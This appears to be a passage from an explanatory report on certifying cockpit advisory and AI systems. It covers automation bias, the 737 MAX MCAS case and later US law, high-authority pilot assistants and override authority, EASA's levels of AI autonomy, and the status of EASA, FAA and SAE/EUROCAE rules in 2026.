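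The experiments on automation bias give reason to doubt that pilots will catch wrong advice as reliably as this argument needs. Suppose sensor faults make an adviser recommend shutting down the wrong engine once in 100,000 flight hours, and that following the advice would be hazardous. The limit for a hazardous failure is 1 in 10 million. The system just meets it if pilots reject 99 percent of the wrong recommendations:

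1/100,000 × 0.01 = 1/10,000,000

If pilots reject only 60 percent of the wrong advice, as they did with the poor route to San Antonio in the flight-planning experiment, hazardous shutdowns happen 40 times as often as the limit allows. To meet the limit, the adviser would have to be wrong no more than once in 4 million hours. An applicant who had classified wrong advice as minor might never do this calculation, and would have developed the software only to level D.

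To show with 95 percent confidence that pilots catch at least 99 percent of wrong advice, an applicant would need 299 independent trials, even if the pilots missed nothing. Pilots in a trial may also be more suspicious than they would be on an ordinary flight after years of good advice. It is safer to classify the severity of wrong advice as if the pilot will follow it, then lower that classification only as far as the evidence allows.

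### What changed after the 737 MAX

MCAS, a function on the Boeing 737 MAX, moved the stabiliser without the pilots' knowledge. Boeing classified an unintended activation in normal flight as "major" because it assumed pilots would recognise the movement and counter it. That classification made it easier to justify relying on one sensor, because the rule that no single fault may cause a failure applies only to catastrophic failures.

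In 2020, a committee of the US House of Representatives reported that Boeing had assumed pilots would respond within four seconds. One of the company's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator in 2012 and considered the result catastrophic. In 2019, the US National Transportation Safety Board had recommended that manufacturers consider how all the alerts and indications from a failure, taken together, would affect the pilots' response.

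Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. Several of its provisions bear on systems that advise or act:

- Manufacturers of large aeroplanes must give the FAA the design details and failure modes of any system that moves the controls or changes the flight path without a command from the crew.
- The FAA must review the assumptions about human behaviour behind a critical design feature before it lets the manufacturer's own staff find that the feature complies.
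- Safety assessments of significant design changes must use realistic pilot response times.
- New large aeroplanes need an alerting system that distinguishes warnings, cautions and advisories and helps the crew prioritise their response.

Congress set a deadline of December 2022 for the alerting requirement, which would have applied to two versions of the 737 MAX that the FAA had not yet certified. That month, Congress exempted them on the condition that Boeing add another source of angle-of-attack data and a way for pilots to silence false stall and overspeed warnings.

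These changes make it harder for a manufacturer to leave an automatic function out of the documents a regulator sees. They also make assumptions about pilots visible, so others can challenge them. But the law doesn't specify a realistic response time, so regulators and manufacturers still have to settle that for each system. For an advisory system, they would also need to know whether the response was right, since a pilot can follow bad advice quickly.

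### An assistant with access to most of the controls

The hazards are greater for an assistant that can operate nearly everything in the cockpit. Driscoll's *Cyber Safety and Security for Pilot Assistance* presents Honeywell's work for NASA on such assistants, which could be onboard automation, a crew on the ground, or both. They could help a tired crew, take over from an incapacitated pilot, or allow airlines to fly with one pilot.

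An assistant that had to replace a pilot would need to control fuel, electrical power, landing gear, brakes, de-icing and many of the circuit breakers, as well as the flight controls. Driscoll thought supporters of the idea might be picturing a connection only to the flight controls. The assistant might also have to override the pilot's controls, since a dying pilot could fall on the stick. It could become a single point of failure for the whole aircraft. Driscoll expected it to need the same reliability as the flight controls, which means no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours.

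Circuit breakers illustrate how much equipment this could involve. A breaker has to open when a short circuit might start a fire but stay closed when it feeds something essential, so neither position is always safe. It takes four breakers to tolerate any one sticking open or closed, arranged in two parallel branches with two breakers in series on each. If one sticks open, the other branch carries the current, and if one sticks closed, the other breaker in its branch can still cut the current off.

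If two of the assistant's computers disagree, the system can shut down to prevent a wrong action or continue with one of them to keep the assistant available, but it can't guarantee both. Some faults also make a computer give different information to different parts of the system. Tolerating one such fault requires at least four separate units and three independent communication paths.

Driscoll then considered who should have the final say. If the assistant may override a pilot who is trying to crash the aircraft, somebody or something has to decide when a pilot is doing that. Whoever or whatever decides has ultimate authority on every flight, including those with a sound pilot and a faulty or hacked assistant. If the pilot always has the final say, the assistant can't stop a pilot who intends harm. Designers have to choose between these risks, and a consent button doesn't avoid the choice,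 because a suicidal pilot would refuse consent.

A second team on the ground could check the first team's commands. But the teams would need separate communication links, and an airline would have to pay for two ground crews to replace one cockpit crew, even if each ground crew could cover several aircraft.

Returning control to a pilot is also hazardous. Pilots often leave the cockpit to investigate something abnormal, such as a smell of smoke, and the fault causing it could soon disable the assistant. Even a pilot in the cockpit may be slow to recover. On an Air Canada Boeing 767, a pilot who had just woken mistook the planet Venus for another aircraft and dived to avoid it, injuring 16 people. On Aeroflot flight 593, the captain's son accidentally disengaged part of the autopilot, and the crew could not get back into their seats and regain control in time to prevent a crash that killed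 all 75 people on board.

The presentation uses engineering arguments and past accidents. It includes no cost figures or trial of an actual assistant, but its argument about authority doesn't depend on them. It follows from this argument that if a system relies on an override, the pilot's disconnect switch has to work through wiring the assistant can't control. Driscoll thought a high-authority assistant might be acceptable sooner on cargo flights or restricted routes than on ordinary passenger flights.

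### EASA's levels of authority

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) classifies AI by how much it leaves to people. EASA's 2026 paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities describes four broad levels. The finer divisions below come from Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* and mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a personal blog's summary of EASA's latest concept paper.

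| Level | What the system does | Who holds authority |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information in the background, with no link to a decision | The human |
| 1A: augmentation | Helps the human perceive or analyse information | The human |
| 1B: assistance | Helps the human choose a decision or action | The human |
| 2A: cooperation | Acts to help the human reach a goal | The human, who can override at any time |
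| 2B: collaboration | Works with the human towards a shared goal and can decide and act | Mainly the human, who has released some authority |
| 3A: advanced automation | Decides and acts | The system, although a human can intervene |
| 3B: advanced automation | Decides and acts | The system, with no human intervention |

SECURE, which recommended shutting down an engine and left the crew to do it, would fit level 1B. A system that carries out checklist steps automatically would be at level 2, whether it first waits for the pilot's approval or for a countdown to end. EASA's scale therefore puts management by consent and management by exception in the same broad level, although a pilot's silence stops the action under the first and allows it under the second. An applicant would have to specify this difference in the description of the crew's role. EASA expects that role to be workable and warns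 that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

Whether these levels apply to rule-based advisers depends partly on how engineers build them. Waller's slides, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, list expert systems and inference engines under "logic- and knowledge-based" AI. According to the blog summary, EASA's paper excludes traditional programs, in which people write every rule into the code and can trace it, but includes programs in which a reasoning engine draws its own inferences from a knowledge base.

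By that test, TCAS and ECAM are conventional software, while the second stage of DRAPhyS, which searches for its own explanations, would count as AI. The four oil rules would be conventional if a programmer wrote them directly into the code, but might be AI if an inference engine read them from a file. The advice would be the same either way, including the failure to detect a slow leak, so a manufacturer with a small rule base has some reason to write it as ordinary code and avoid the new requirements.

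EASA treats larger knowledge-based systems differently because nobody can test every chain of inference they might produce. According to the blog, EASA's approach is to define the conditions in which the system may operate, check that its knowledge is correct and complete for those conditions, and monitor it in service. This would help with errors like the 150-degree limit, provided the people checking the knowledge are familiar with the new engine.

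The paper also proposes credit for a "net safety benefit", which would let a system that makes flying safer overall qualify for a software assurance level one step lower than usual, unless its failure could be catastrophic. Garmin made a similar argument for less redundancy in Autoland. The King Air flight over Colorado showed the weakness of that argument, which is that the benefit depends on who ends up using the system.

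### Where the rules stood in late 2026

EASA published its first proposed AI rules, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. The proposal covers machine learning at levels 1 and 2, and knowledge-based systems will follow. Public comments closed in March 2026, and in September the agency had not yet published its responses, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal will apply the general requirements to areas such as aircraft design and air traffic management. In November 2025, EASA planned to issue it in 2026, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*.

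The concept paper with the new material on symbolic AI, also called knowledge-based systems, appeared on 3 June 2026, and EASA (2026) invited comments until 12 August. The paper also covers level 3. It is guidance that will feed into later rules and is not yet binding.

The draft rules contain some firm limits. EASA told Halldale that it would initially restrict how critical an AI system's function can be, and would not allow safety-related systems to keep learning in service. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants stricter limits. It argues that humans must remain the only decision-makers and objects to any framework that might give AI operational authority, "even limited". That position would rule out much of level 2, including, if taken literally, some automatic actions that a pilot could cancel. It would not prevent a pilot who keeps all the authority from approving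 whatever the system recommends.

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, applies to aircraft mainly through EU aviation rules. Its Article 108 amends the EU's basic aviation law to require officials to consider the Act's requirements for high-risk systems when they write rules on AI safety components. These requirements include risk management, data quality, transparency and human oversight. A manufacturer therefore deals with aviation regulators and doesn't need a separate approval under the Act for the same equipment. The Act's article on human oversight mentions automation bias, so EASA has a legal reason to ask whether pilots will question a system's advice, as well as whether they can reject it.

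In the United States, the FAA has kept more closely to its existing requirements. Its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* says the general regulations for aircraft systems should be adequate for AI that engineers train beforehand and then freeze. It treats AI that continues to learn in flight as a research topic. The main gap it identifies is traceability, because developers can't trace thousands of learned numbers back to written requirements, as DO-178C's method requires.

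In the roadmap, the FAA also rejects the language that many designers of associate systems used. It says AI can perform autopilot functions but "cannot be a copilot", because describing it as a person obscures who is responsible. When automation takes over a pilot's task, the system's designer becomes responsible for it. This is clear when the system acts automatically, but less clear when a pilot approves a recommendation without being able to check it.

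The FAA wants to gain experience with lower-risk uses before moving to critical ones, and has been agreeing on requirements with companies project by project. Advisory functions are an obvious place to start, but they are also where an applicant is most likely to assume that a pilot will catch the errors. FOR-DEC AI, shown at EASA's AI conference in September 2026, helps crews compare options. Its developer, Kairós, said "the pilot remains the decision-maker" and that crews would be able to trace the system's reasoning. A regulator would still need evidence of how often crews trace that reasoning when the system is wrong.

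To fill the gap in DO-178C, a joint committee of SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE has also been writing a standard for equipment that uses machine learning, ARP6983/ED-324, since 2019. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication. The committee released its seventh draft for open consultation, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EUROCAE, SAE finalize draft standards for AI-based aeronautical products' development and certification*. EUROCAE's work list includes a report on human factors due at the end of 2026 and supporting information for the standard due in mid-2027.

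In June 2026, the FAA and EASA announced that their leaders would regularly review progress on certification and flight deck automation (Ryan, 2026, *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals*). Closer cooperation could spare manufacturers from proving the same thing in two ways. For now, the machine-learning standard will be of little use to a company with a large rule-based adviser, because the adviser's rules come from experts, not training data. The company would have to rely on DO-178C for the software, on EASA's unfinished guidance for the knowledge in the rules, and on its own simulator trials to show what pilots do with the advice.
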